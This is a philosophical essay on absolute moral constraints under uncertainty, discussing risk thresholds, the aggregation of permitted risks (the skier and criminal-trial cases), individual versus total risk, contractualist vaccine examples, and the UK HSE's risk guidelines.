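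Tarsney points out that the argument also works with finite values, such as 9,001 for keeping the promise and −9,001 for breaking it, because 9,001 is more than the game can offer. But an absolutist wants a threshold that holds however large the benefits are. If the game were worth 10,000, a duty worth 9,001 would be too small, and dominance would again forbid going only at a probability of 1. Any finite value is smaller than some possible benefit, so the absolutist has to give restraint unlimited positive weight.

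The assumption that respecting a constraint has unlimited value is easier to accept for promises than for killing. Someone who keeps a promise to help Petunia paint a house gives up an afternoon, and she has reason to be grateful. People ordinarily accomplish nothing by refraining from killing. Nozick treats constraints as limits on the pursuit of goals, and on that view there is no obvious reason to count respecting one as an achievement of unlimited value. A defender can reply that the numbers measure the strength of the agent's reasons, and that an overriding reason not to kill is the same thing as an overriding reason to refrain from killing. That seems a fair reading of Tarsney's model, but it has the curious consequence that leaving a revolver on a table has unlimited worth if firing it would have killed somebody, and hardly any worth if it would not.

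Tarsney mentions separate work in which he considers agents who are also unsure about many other things that affect the value of all their options equally. This background uncertainty can make one option dominate another when it otherwise would not. He says it is then enough to assume either that breaking a constraint is bad or that respecting it is good. The threshold can be very close to zero, and it is lower for graver wrongs. But it depends on how much background uncertainty the agent has, so two people with the same evidence about a revolver could face different limits because one was less sure about unrelated matters. In his paper on deontology, Tarsney also does not argue that deontologists should accept this kind of uncertainty.

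### What 0.5 would mean for killing

A threshold of 0.5 may be about right for promises to paint houses, but it is alarmingly high for killing. The probability that a six-chambered revolver kills is about 0.17 with one bullet, about 0.33 with two, and 0.5 with three. Stochastic dominance alone would therefore not forbid someone from playing Russian roulette on a stranger with two bullets in the gun, or a laboratory from releasing a system with a 49% chance of killing somebody. Tarsney himself raises the case of a judge who thinks there is a 0.49 probability that the defendant is innocent. Surely she should still worry about punishing an innocent person.

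One of his two main replies is that when the probability is below 0.5, an agent could fall back on consequentialist reasoning, so the results would be no worse than those of the best form of consequentialism. This will not satisfy many absolutists, who object to consequentialism precisely because it might require the judge to convict for the good effects.

His better reply is that avoiding dominated options may be only one requirement among several. Below 0.5, dominance merely fails to forbid the act, and a deontologist can add stricter principles for graver wrongs. Everyone would still have to think it more likely than not that an act breaks no constraint before performing it. This is a real result, and more than critics of the threshold rule had allowed. However, an absolutist who wants a limit of 0.1% for killing has to find it elsewhere, and the arbitrariness objection applies to whatever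 figure she finds. Tarsney accepts that the differing gravity of constraints leaves a difficulty that deontologists will struggle to overcome fully. (He also answers the separate objection that permitted risks can add up to a forbidden one.)

### Thresholds that depend on what is at stake

Intuitively, the threshold should be lower for killing than for breaking a promise, and lower still for killing many people. Barrington proposes a rule with this feature. It gives each outcome both a "duty value", which measures how seriously the agent would be violating her duties, and an ordinary value, which includes the benefits. In Barrington's illustration, killing someone has a duty value of −10 million and breaking a promise −10,000. The agent rules out any act whose expected duty value is below −1,000, then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value overall.

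These figures imply a different probability threshold for each wrong:

| Possible wrong | Forbidden if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| Breaking one promise | 1 in 10 |
| Killing one person | 1 in 10,000 |
| Killing two people | 1 in 20,000 |
| Killing eight billion people | 1 in 80 trillion |

(Barrington's thesis gives 1 in 5,000 for two killings, but that does not fit its other numbers.)

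The last row concerns another of Gary's cars. If he takes the safe car to work, he has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. The second car is just as unlikely to crash, but its battery powers the safety system for the world's nuclear weapons, and a crash would launch them all. A fixed threshold of 1 in 10,000 would not rule out either car. Gary would then have to weigh benefits against harms, and a large enough benefit could justify taking the second car. Barrington's rule forbids him to drive it, however large the benefit.

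This may no longer be absolutism, since moderates also multiply the gravity of a wrong by its probability. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* offers a test. A moral constraint depends only on the features that make an act right or wrong, such as whether it shows respect for people, and not on the good that the act produces. By this test, a threshold can fall as the number of victims rises, because killing more people is a greater wrong, but it cannot rise with the benefits. Tarsney's version with background uncertainty seems to fail the test, because it tolerates a higher risk when restraint would have worse consequences.

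Barrington's rule passes only with a qualification. If saving lives is a duty of the same rank as not killing, both count toward the same total, so the rule could permit someone to kill a person with certainty in order to save enough others. Barrington acknowledges this and suggests that stricter absolutists give each duty its own value and limit. An absolute constraint on killing requires either that version or one that ranks not killing above saving lives.

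Some deontologists may still dislike so much arithmetic. Tarsney thinks that a view sensitive to both probability and gravity comes under pressure to weigh everything by expected value, and so to lose much of what made it deontological. Lazar argues in *Duty and Doubt* that the central tenets of simple decision theory should not put deontologists off. Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, looks for an alternative to making restrictions interact with probabilities. But the arithmetic does have an advantage for an absolutist. Once she has set a limit for one killing, she doesn't have to choose separate limits for two or for eight billion. She still has to explain why the limit for one killing should be 1 in 10,000.

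Barrington discusses an explanation of such a threshold proposed by Lazar and Lee-Stronach, who suppose that the total value of ordinary goods has a ceiling, however many of those goods there are. If the ceiling is 1,000 and killing someone has a value of −10 million, a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing has an expected value of −1,000, which no quantity of ordinary goods can outweigh. This version also removes the sudden jump at the threshold, because the required benefit rises smoothly with the risk until no benefit is large enough. A risk of 1 in 20,000 requires a benefit worth more than 500, and a risk of 1 in 11,000 requires one worth more than about 909.

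The ceiling still needs a justification, and it can have strange effects. Barrington imagines that Gary can save a life by taking a car that removes carbon from the air, at an extra cost of $1. Obviously he should. Suppose he will also save five million other people by turning up to work, whichever car he takes. If there is a ceiling on the value of saving lives, five million lives may come so close to it that saving one more is worth less than the dollar. An absolutist could avoid this by putting a ceiling on the value of pleasure and money but not on the value of lives saved. But then saving enough lives would justify killing someone for certain, which she denies.

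### Russian roulette with 100,000 revolvers

Low-risk Russian roulette, the game with one loaded revolver among 100,000, would be a problem even for a well-justified threshold. Smith sets the threshold at one in 500,000 for the sake of argument. The neighbour's chance of death is one in 600,000, so the game would be allowed. Lowering the threshold to one in a million would forbid this game, but not one with 200,000 revolvers, in which the chance is one in 1.2 million. For any threshold above zero, some number of revolvers brings the chance of death below it. With enough revolvers, any threshold low enough to forbid the game would also forbid making toast.

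A defender of the threshold rule could point out that an act below the threshold still needs a sufficient benefit, and that shooting at people for fun has no benefit worth counting. This rules out playing for the thrill of the danger, but not playing to win a slice of toast because one's toaster is broken. The man who does that gets the same benefit as someone who makes toast in the ordinary way, perhaps at a lower risk to his neighbour. Varying the threshold with the stakes does not help either, since one person's life is at stake in both cases.

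One response is to accept the result and say that with enough revolvers the game is as innocent as making breakfast. Smith agrees that adding revolvers may make the game less bad, but he thinks it never becomes equivalent to an everyday activity, because a bystander could still permissibly use force to stop it. Our reaction also doesn't seem to be simply a judgement of the player's character. Smith describes a man who doesn't want toast but switches on his toaster solely to put his neighbour in slight danger. Something is very wrong with him, but if the neighbour broke the man's fingers to stop him, we would soon side with the man.

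The knowledge rule does better here. The man making toast knows that he will not kill his neighbour, while the player, who knows only the odds, arguably does not know that his chamber is empty. But the same reasoning would forbid the airline to fly. Smith proposes to measure risk partly by how much explanation a death would need. The bullet had to be in some chamber, so no special explanation is needed if it is in the one the player fires. A fatal fire would need one, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. Smith adds that a limit on this kind of risk is compatible with a limit on probability, so an absolutist could forbid acts that exceed either.

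## How permitted risks add up to a forbidden one

A limit on the probability of killing an innocent person is easiest to apply to a single act. When someone performs several risky acts, the risk from each may be below the limit while the chance that at least one of them kills an innocent person is above it.

### The two skiers

The best-known version of this objection is in Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). This is Michael Smith, not the Smith of the revolver cases. A skier heading down a mountain is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save them only by shooting the skier dead, but he does not know whether the skier means to kill them or has failed to notice the danger.

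The marksman believes that he may kill a murderer to protect the victims, but that it is absolutely forbidden to kill an innocent person, even one who is about to cause deaths by accident. Suppose the probability threshold for killing an innocent person is 5%, and on his evidence there is a 4% chance that the skier is innocent. He may then shoot, because the risk is below the threshold and saving ten people is a large benefit.

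Now add a second skier on a different path, who will set off another avalanche and kill ten other people. There is a 4% chance that he is innocent too, and whether one skier is innocent has no bearing on whether the other is. By the same reasoning, the marksman may shoot the second skier. But if he shoots both, the probability that he kills at least one innocent person is

1 − (0.96 × 0.96) = 0.0784,

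or 7.84%, which is above the threshold. Shooting both is therefore absolutely forbidden, and would be even if each avalanche threatened ten thousand people. The marksman may shoot the first skier and may shoot the second, but he may not shoot both. Since the two cases are exactly alike, he also has no reason to let one group die rather than the other.

The 7.84% figure depends on the two risks being independent. If the skiers were either both murderers or both innocent, the chance of killing an innocent person would stay at 4%, and if at most one of them could be innocent, it would be 8%.

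Smaller risks only postpone the problem. If someone performs n acts, each with an independent probability p of killing an innocent person, the probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a threshold of 5%, the total risk passes the limit after the following number of acts:

| Risk of each act | Number of acts that takes the total above 5% |
|---|---|
| 4% | 2 |
| 1% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 52 |
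| 0.01% | 513 |
| One in a million | 51,294 |

### Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong

The skier case is a problem for the threshold rule because of a principle called agglomeration. Under this principle, if each of two independent acts is permissible, doing both is permissible. In Huemer's version, which he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", if it is appropriate for someone to do A whether or not she does B, and to do B whether or not she does A, then it is appropriate for her to do both.

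The words "whether or not" exclude cases like Susan's. She works for a bomb squad and can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but it will explode if she cuts both. She may make either cut alone but not both. This is not a counterexample to Huemer's principle, because she may cut the red wire only if she leaves the blue one alone. By contrast, shooting one skier does not change what happens when the marksman shoots the other, so it is hard to see how two permissible shootings could be forbidden together.

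Tarsney states the principle in terms of what a person ought to do, which makes the result worse. Suppose the marksman has a duty to save people when he permissibly can. Then he ought to shoot the first skier and ought to shoot the second, but he is absolutely forbidden to shoot both, so he will act wrongly whatever he does.

Permission to shoot each skier should add up to permission to shoot both, even though reasonable beliefs often don't add up in this way. A historian can reasonably believe every sentence in her book while expecting the book to contain a mistake somewhere, and she can hold all of these beliefs at once. The marksman, however, has to shoot both skiers or spare at least one, and the threshold rule gives him conflicting answers about which he may do.

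### Criminal trials

Some absolutists would dismiss the skier case because they think it can be permissible to kill an innocent person who threatens others' lives. Huemer therefore prefers an example based on Anscombe's prohibition on knowingly punishing an innocent person, which is much less controversial.

Let t be the threshold above which a risk of punishing an innocent person is forbidden, and suppose that courts punish a defendant only if the probability that he is innocent is below one thousandth of t. If t is 5%, this limit is 1 in 20,000, which is surely stricter than any real court's standard. But a large society holds many trials. If courts convicted a million defendants whose probability of innocence was just below the limit, about fifty of them would be innocent, and it is practically certain that at least one would be. The probability that the policy punishes an innocent person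 is therefore far above t, even though the probability for each conviction is far below it. Huemer argues that if it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, it also seems wrong to set up a system that one knows will punish some.

An absolutist could answer that nobody in this system knowingly punishes an innocent person. Each judge has excellent evidence that the defendant in front of her is guilty, and the legislators who created the courts know only that some unidentified defendants will be innocent. The distinction is reasonable, but it means the limit applies to each conviction and not to the policy, and the absolutist still has to explain why.

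### Lee-Stronach's impossibility result

Limiting something other than probability does not solve the problem. An absolutist could limit the expected number of killings to 0.05, for example, but two acts with 0.04 expected killings each would still exceed that limit together. Lee-Stronach considers theories that judge whether an act is absolutely forbidden solely by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities. His argument for thresholds showed that such a theory must set a limit on risk if it gives a verdict on every act, permits some risky acts and absolutely forbids others. He adds the condition that the theory gives the same verdict on morally equivalent acts, including a series of acts described one by one and the same series described as a whole. He proves that no such theory can meet all these conditions without contradicting itself.

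The proof also assumes that each morally relevant feature of an act counts for the same amount whatever other features the act has. Given this assumption, a series of permissible risky acts must also be permissible when described as a single course of action. But the combined risk of a long enough series will exceed any limit on risk, so the theory must also forbid it.

The result depends mainly on the condition about equivalent acts, where Lee-Stronach assumes that a series of acts has no moral features beyond those of the acts that make it up. A defender of the threshold rule may think the skier case disproves this assumption, since the series has a 7.84% chance of killing an innocent person and neither shooting alone has that high a chance. The result doesn't settle whether the assumption is true, but it shows that the defender has to deny it.

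Lee-Stronach mentions three ways to block this objection. One could hold that there is a privileged way of dividing conduct into acts, that a series of acts acquires moral features of its own, or that the limit varies with the situation so that no series of permissible acts ever amounts to a forbidden one. His example of the second approach is Tenenbaum, who holds that moral rules apply primarily to intentional acts and that risk changes which act a person is performing. On this view, a plan to run many risks need not be the same kind of act as running one. The difficulty for all three approaches is to avoid inventing a distinction only because it blocks the objection.

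A second proof replaces the condition about equivalent acts with one about forced choices. If an agent has only two options, and one is less wrongful and otherwise just as good, then that one must be permissible and the other impermissible. Suppose a lorry's brakes fail, and the driver can steer left, with a 10% chance of killing a pedestrian, or right, with a 40% chance. She should steer left, but both risks exceed a 5% threshold, so a theory that makes permissibility depend only on each act's own prospect forbids both.

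Some absolutists accept that in some situations every option is wrong, and they could add that steering right is worse. That seems to misdescribe the driver, who has done nothing wrong if she steers left. The other possibility is to let the limit depend on the available alternatives. Lee-Stronach proposes a solution of this sort and argues that it can meet all of the conditions without giving up absolute constraints.

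### The separate claims of individuals

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defend the threshold rule against the skier case by asking why killing an innocent person is wrong. If it is wrong because the victim is entitled to object, the marksman has to consider each skier's objection separately. Each skier can object that there is a 4% chance that he himself is innocent, but not that the other might be, so nobody has an objection based on the combined risk of 7.84%.

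As Huemer understands this reply, the threshold limits the risk that an agent imposes on any one person, not the risk that at least one person will suffer. The marksman may therefore shoot both skiers. The criminal courts may also continue to operate, because they impose only a small risk of undeserved punishment on any one person, even though they will almost certainly punish some innocent people.

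This reply works better for absolutists about rights than for most others, because rights belong to particular people. It is less useful to someone who thinks killing the innocent is forbidden for a reason unrelated to the victim's claims, such as its effect on the killer's character.

Huemer answers that two risks can fall on the same person. Suppose that a judge sentences one man for two unrelated crimes, and that for each crime there is an independent 4% chance that he did not commit it. Each sentence is below the 5% threshold, but the chance that he suffers at least one undeserved punishment is 7.84%. Agglomeration fails again, this time with only one person to object. Huemer grants that such cases are rarer than those in which the risks fall on different people, and that the failure may seem less troubling. Perhaps it is even correct, since the man does have a stronger complaint about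 the two sentences together than about either alone. But anyone who accepts this has given up agglomeration for one person, and can no longer treat it as a principle that every moral theory must respect. (Huemer has a separate objection, which concerns acts that impose a small risk on each of a great many people.)

### A limit on the whole course of action

Hawley (2008), in *Moral Absolutism Defended*, also replies to Jackson and Smith. As Huemer roughly states Hawley's view, the threshold applies to sequences of acts as well as to single acts. The marksman may shoot either skier, but after shooting one he may not shoot the other, because that would take his total risk above 5%.

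This view is compatible with Huemer's principle. On this view, whether the marksman may shoot the second skier depends on whether he shoots the first, so the two shootings resemble Susan's two wires. But the bomb connects the wires, while only the marksman's total risk connects the skiers. Because he has already saved ten people by shooting the first skier, he may not shoot the second, and the ten people under the second avalanche will die.

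Huemer finds the view somewhat plausible for two acts, but not at all plausible for very many. Suppose courts follow the policy of convicting only when the probability of innocence is below 1 in 20,000. If each conviction fell just below that limit, the 1,026th would bring the total risk above 5%. The courts would then have to stop punishing people, however strong the evidence against the next defendant. To avoid this, an absolutist would have to demand a standard of proof that hardly any prosecution could meet, or raise the risk threshold so high that it gave an individual defendant almost no protection.

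A limit on the total risk also requires deciding whose risks to count. If everyone's risks count, a person may be forbidden to do something today because a stranger took a risk yesterday. A jury would have to consider every other jury's risk of having convicted an innocent person, and the standard of proof would rise towards certainty as the number of trials grew.

If only the agent's own risks count, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. With a 5% limit, a jury that had never convicted anyone could convict if it was 95% sure of the defendant's guilt. A jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would have to be about 99% sure, since 0.96 × 0.99 is just over 0.95. Jurors who had served different numbers of times might need different standards in the same trial. Defendants would have good reason to complain, because their protection would depend on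 the jurors' past rather than on their own cases. Tarsney similarly finds it implausible that one person may take a risk that another may not, merely because the other has used up more of her lifetime "moral risk budget".

Counting only the agent's own risks also leaves unclear how to count a risk once its outcome is known. Suppose the marksman shoots the first skier, searches his rucksack and finds a written plan for the murders. On his new evidence he has not killed an innocent person, so shooting the second skier would bring the total to only 4%. If he had not opened the rucksack, the same shot would be forbidden. If he had instead found proof that the first skier was innocent, the probability that his whole course of action includes killing an innocent person would be 1, whatever he did next. The limit would then either forbid everything or give him no guidance about the second skier.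 A defender could avoid this by continuing to count the original 4% whatever the marksman learns, but then the total would no longer measure how likely he is to have killed an innocent person.

Adding up an agent's risks over time is even harder when the agent is an institution. A court that has sat for two centuries would have less room for error than one that opened last week. A government could reset the total to zero by closing the old court and founding a new one, just as a developer could set up a new company for each AI system it released. Treating the successor as the same agent would prevent this, but it would also bring back the problem of holding people responsible for risks that others took before them.

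### Tarsney's treatment of sequences

Tarsney takes nearly the opposite approach, which he calls Minimalism. The threshold applies only to simple options, those available in a single choice. A series of choices has no prospect of its own to compare with the threshold. Its moral status, if it has one, follows from the status of the choices it contains and the logic of permission and obligation. The marksman may shoot each skier, so if permission to do each of two things implies permission to do both, he may shoot both.

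Tarsney's reason is that deontologists do not trade off one breach of a constraint against others. Nozick, for example, holds that A may not kill B to stop W from committing three murders. Tarsney thinks the same holds when all the breaches would be the same person's, so an absolutist should not lie now even if that is the only way to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. He concludes that deontological theories evaluate each choice separately and assign no value to combinations of choices. He calls this a very rough argument, and it does seem to leave a gap, because someone who refuses to tell a lie now to prevent her own later lies can still think, when she is making plans, that it matters how her risks will add up.

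Jackson and Smith give a further case that challenges anyone who relies on the difference between one choice and two. Suppose the marksman could kill both skiers with a single bullet. Doing so looks like one act with a 7.84% chance of killing an innocent person. It would be very strange if he were allowed to kill both men, but only with two bullets.

Tarsney replies that the marksman still makes two choices and carries them out with one movement. He compares the case to a machine with four buttons. The red button sends your friend a white lie about his haircut, the green one steals $1,000 from a large corporation and gives it to charity, the yellow one does both, and the blue one does neither. You press only one button, but in the morally relevant sense you make two choices, whether to lie and whether to steal. Tarsney tentatively suggests that the number of choices depends on how many things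 the agent can control independently. The marksman can control separately whether each skier lives, so he has two choices, however many bullets he uses.

But now suppose that the marksman cannot shoot the skiers separately. He must either kill both with one bullet or spare both and let twenty people die. He now makes one choice instead of two, and shooting carries a risk above the threshold, so he must not shoot. Minimalism therefore implies that he may kill both skiers with one bullet only if he could also have shot them one at a time. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive. He also admits that he has not worked out how to count choices, and that this may be fatal to his proposal.

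The same problem seems to affect the courts. A judge decides each case separately, so Minimalism permits her to convict whenever the evidence is strong enough. But a legislature that could only accept or reject an entire criminal justice system would be making a single choice, and if it accepted, the courts would almost certainly punish innocent people. If the threshold applies to that choice, the legislature must reject a system in which each conviction would be permissible. The reply based on individual claims handles both cases more easily, because a skier's objection doesn't depend on whether the marksman could have shot him separately, and a defendant's objection doesn't depend on who set up the courts.

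### From one small risk to ten certain deaths

Tarsney thinks that agglomeration is only a symptom of a deeper difficulty for absolutists, who must distinguish between cases that seem morally alike. He presents it as a sorites, an argument that reaches a surprising conclusion through a series of small steps. Each of the following is supposed to be permissible if the one before it is:

1. One person runs a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten innocent people.
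2. A thousand people do the same, at different times and places. The risks are independent, and each falls on a different person and saves a different group of ten.
3. One person takes all thousand risks in the course of her life, deciding on each separately.
4. She takes them all at the same moment by pressing a thousand buttons. (Tarsney makes her an alien with a thousand fingers.)
5. She makes the same thousand decisions but carries them out with a master button.
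6. The separate buttons are gone, so she can only press the master button or not.
7. The risks are no longer independent. They are now linked in such a way that exactly ten innocent people are certain to die.
8. She knows the names of the ten.

In the last case, she kills ten identified innocent people, with certainty, to save ten thousand. Absolutism forbids this, so an absolutist must reject one of the steps.

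Rejecting the first step brings back paralysis or leaves people who are uncertain without guidance. Tarsney sees no reasonable way to accept the first step and reject the second. At the second step, the probability that somebody innocent dies is about 99.996%, but each of the thousand people has done only what the person in the first step did. An absolutist could stop the argument at the third step by limiting the risk from each agent's whole course of action, but that would mean a lifetime limit on the risk each agent may impose. To stop at the fourth or fifth, an absolutist would have to say that it matters how close together the acts are or how many movements they require.

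Tarsney would stop at the sixth case. He regards this as the least implausible option, although it makes pressing the master button wrong once the separate buttons are taken away, just as the marksman may not fire when he can only hit both skiers. Some absolutists will prefer to stop at the seventh case, where the deaths become certain. But the sixth case already had an expected toll of ten innocent deaths, and the actual toll could have been far higher, so it is odd to permit that risk and forbid a certain loss of exactly ten.

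An absolutist who relies on the separate claims of individuals can accept the seventh step if her threshold is above 1%, because each of the thousand people still has only a 1% chance of being killed while innocent. She can reject the eighth because the agent now knows which ten innocent people she will kill. Tarsney objects that the agent could then make the killings permissible by avoiding learning who the victims are. The absolutist might reply that deliberately avoiding this knowledge is itself wrong. But if nobody can find out who the victims are, that reply doesn't apply, and she would have to permit an act that is certain to kill ten innocent people.

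## Risk to each person and risk that someone dies

Individual risk is the probability that an act kills a given person, and total risk is the probability that it kills at least one person. The two can differ greatly. In the case of the thousand buttons, once the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, the individual risk is still 1% but the total risk is 100%.

An absolutist who relies on the separate claims of individuals limits the risk to each person. As Huemer states the rule, an act is wrong, whatever its benefits, if the probability that it violates some particular person's rights is above the threshold.

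This suits a view like that of Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, on which rights belong to persons one by one. Nozick objected to talk of an overall social good because no one enjoys the total. By the same reasoning, no one bears a total risk. If a hundred people each run an independent 0.01% risk of death, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them dies, but none of them runs a 1% risk. A limit on total risk would also make each person's protection depend on how many others are at risk. Someone facing a 0.01% risk might have an absolute claim against it if enough others faced it too, but not if she faced it alone.

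### The pond and the river

David McCarthy tested limits on individual risk with a case that Smith retells. A man wants to get rid of a large quantity of a toxic chemical. He could secretly tip it into a pond he shares with his neighbour, who would then have a 1-in-1,000 chance of coming to harm. Or he could tip it into a river with a million people living downstream, each of whom would have a one-in-a-million chance. If those risks are independent, the probability that the river option harms at least one person is

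1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.632,

or about 63%. (Smith's paper gives 64%.) The expected number of people harmed is 1 for the river and 0.001 for the pond.

A limit on individual risk of 1 in 10,000 would absolutely forbid dumping the chemical in the pond but not in the river, although the river is a thousand times worse by expected harm. A defender of the limit can reply that an act below it still needs a sufficient benefit, and that saving the cost of proper disposal is not one. This answers McCarthy's original case. But suppose the chemical is a by-product of a medicine that will save thousands of lives, and it has to go somewhere. The benefit might then justify using the river, which will probably harm someone, but nothing could justify using the pond, even though that will almost certainly harm nobody.

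McCarthy's own view is that every risk infringes a right, so the river involves a million infringements and the pond only one. Smith agrees that this gives a better verdict. But McCarthy measures the strength of a claim partly by probability, so each person downstream has a claim only a thousandth as strong as the neighbour's. If strength matters, the river is worse than the pond only when we add the million weak claims together. McCarthy can do that, but an absolutist who defended the individual limit by saying that nobody bears a total risk can hardly do the same.

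### Huemer's three tactics

Huemer makes the difficulty much more severe with the example of Joe, a soldier in a just war. Any of three tactics would end the war and save many times more people than it killed. Killing non-combatants violates their rights, but killing enemy combatants violates nobody's, and the limit on the risk to each person is 10%.

1. Joe can shoot the enemy leader's brother, which will frighten the leader into surrendering. There is a 10.1% chance that the brother is an innocent non-combatant.
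2. He can bomb a building containing 500 people. There is a 10% chance that all of them are innocent non-combatants and a 90% chance that all are combatants.
3. He can have a computer pick one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile. Each city contains a million innocent people.

| Tactic | Risk of wrongful death to each person | Chance that an innocent person dies | Expected innocent deaths |
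|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting the brother | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bombing the building | 10% | 10% | 50 |
| Destroying a random city | 10% | 100% | 1,000,000 |

Almost everyone would rank shooting the brother as the least objectionable and destroying a city as by far the worst. The individual limit forbids only the shooting. If Joe had to choose between shooting the brother and destroying a city, the limit would require him to destroy the city.

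Lowering the limit does not help, because Joe can draw his victims from more groups. With a limit of 0.1%, he would need a thousand groups. No country has a thousand cities of a million people, but a missile that destroys one village chosen at random from a thousand raises the same problem.

A defender might point out that once the computer has picked a city, everyone there faces certain death. The limit forbids Joe to launch the missile if he sees the city's name first, but allows him to start a program that picks the city and launches the missile without showing him the name. It is hard to believe that seeing the name could determine whether Joe may kill a million people.

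The absolutist could instead add a limit on total risk, which would certainly rule out destroying a city. But it would also require closing the criminal courts, since they are practically certain to punish some innocent people. And it would make no difference to the building case, where the total risk is no higher than each person's. Bombing the building is worse than shooting the brother because 500 people may die instead of one, and neither limit depends on how many people may die.

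### Claims beforehand and claims afterwards

The individual limit assumes that a person's claim depends on her prospects before the act. It could instead depend on what happens to whoever is harmed. The fullest debate about this is among contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon in holding that an act is right only if it is justifiable to each person. They also refuse to add up different people's claims, so they would save one person from death rather than spare any number of others a headache, though contractualism is not a theory of absolute rights.

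Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the beforehand view, which philosophers call "ex ante". Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains Frick's argument and rejects it in favour of an afterwards, or "ex post", view. Their main example concerns a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a permanently paralysed leg.
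- Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying from the virus.
- Vaccine 3 protects all the children except for a thousand whose names we know. It cannot work for them because of their genes.

On the beforehand view, we discount each complaint by how unlikely the harm is. A child's complaint against Vaccine 2 is 0.1% as strong as a complaint against certain death, and weaker than a complaint against certain paralysis of a leg. So Vaccine 2 is best and Vaccine 3 is worst. On the afterwards view, we look at the strongest complaint anyone will have once the outcome is known. Vaccine 2 is almost certain to leave at least one child dead, so we should choose Vaccine 1.

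Frick supports his ranking by asking what we would choose for one child, Ann, if we cared only about her. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 and Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99, so we would choose Vaccine 2. The same reasoning applies to every other child, and we can tell even those who later die that we did what was best for them on the evidence we had. Rüger admits to finding this argument "very seductive".

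He objects that it gives too much weight to what we happen to know. Suppose we tested the children and identified the thousand whom Vaccine 3 cannot help, but a computer failure destroyed the results before anyone saw the names. Each child again has a 99.9% chance of survival, so Frick's view permits the vaccine. It would have forbidden the vaccine if the computer had kept working, even though the same thousand children die in either case.

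In a second example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. Zeta's box is made of ordinary glass, and a shot at it will kill her. The other 25 boxes are made of heavy glass, which will stop a bullet but shower the hostage with debris, leaving a permanent disfigurement and a life worth 9.5 instead of 10. You must tell the villain either to shoot at Zeta or to shoot at the other 25, or he will kill them all. Contractualists think you should clearly save Zeta. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage's expected welfare is

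if he shoots at the 25 heavy boxes: (1/26 × 10) + (25/26 × 9.5) ≈ 9.52

if he shoots at the weak box: (25/26 × 10) + (1/26 × 0) ≈ 9.62

so the beforehand view implies that you should let the person in the weak box die. Rüger thinks this brings back the adding up of small harms that contractualists wanted to avoid. The arithmetic supports him, because with 19 other hostages instead of 25, the figures would favour saving the person in the weak box, even though nobody's possible injury would have changed.

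An absolutist cannot adopt these verdicts directly, because her constraint is on what she does herself, and here the virus or the villain does the killing. But Joe's third tactic has the same structure as the opaque boxes. A million people are certain to die, and the act passes the test only because nobody can say beforehand who they will be.

The afterwards view has difficulty with large populations, where even a very small risk to each person makes it nearly certain that someone will die. If that counted as heavily as the death of a named person, air travel would be hard to justify. In another of Frick's cases, we can rescue Jones, a trapped miner, or spend the money to reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of a hundred others. Frick would rescue Jones, because nobody else has as strong a claim. He thinks the afterwards view would require us to abandon Jones, since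 the safety work can be expected to save two lives. Rüger answers that there is only about a 60% chance that two or more miners would die because the safety work wasn't done, and that an afterwards view can take this uncertainty into account. On his version, the probability that people will die matters as well as the risk to each of them.

Frick concedes that we should let Jones die if rescuing him would lead to enough other deaths, as it might if a thousand miners needed the safety work and about twenty would die without it. He explains this by a separate principle about the overall loss of life. Rüger finds the addition ad hoc, and says that supporters of the afterwards view could make a similar one. Still, Frick's concession suggests that an absolutist who adopts his account of individual claims will need something else to deal with large numbers. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism,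 and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly concludes that the beforehand view may not supply a whole ethics of risk, but that it identifies considerations any such ethics needs.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third option, which is to discount complaints by objective risk instead of by risk on the agent's evidence. This would presumably protect Zeta, who is in the weak box whether or not anyone can see her. But people have to act on their evidence, as Jill did with her three drugs. And if the world is deterministic, every objective chance is 0 or 1, so there would be nothing to discount.

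### How a safety regulator uses both kinds of limit

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, has long used separate limits for individual risk and for accidents that kill many people. It published them in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. In June 2025 HSE explained that it was moving the framework to web pages and did not intend to change its principles. The main figures in the 2001 document are:

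| Type of risk | Guideline per year |
|---|---|
| Death of a given worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 |
| Death of a given member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 |
| Death of any given person | Broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 |

The reasoning behind the individual limits is close to an absolutist's. HSE traces limits of this kind to the premise that everyone has "unconditional rights to certain levels of protection", and regards a risk above the limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below the limit, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable, just as the threshold rule permits a risk only when there is a good enough reason for it. But HSE is not an absolutist, since it allows exceptional reasons for keeping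 a dangerous activity going and describes its figures as guidelines. The limits also apply per year, not per act. Someone who lived for 70 years with an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 would have about a 0.7% chance of dying from it.

Limits on the risk to each person would be far too weak on their own. In a country of 60 million people, if everyone faced a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year, about 6,000 people would die annually. HSE says these limits "rarely bite", because most industries are much safer than they require. In agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), for example, about one worker in 13,000 died in 1999–2000. HSE also recognises that the total risk across a population can be unacceptable even when the risk to each person is low, as the public reaction to a railway disaster may show.

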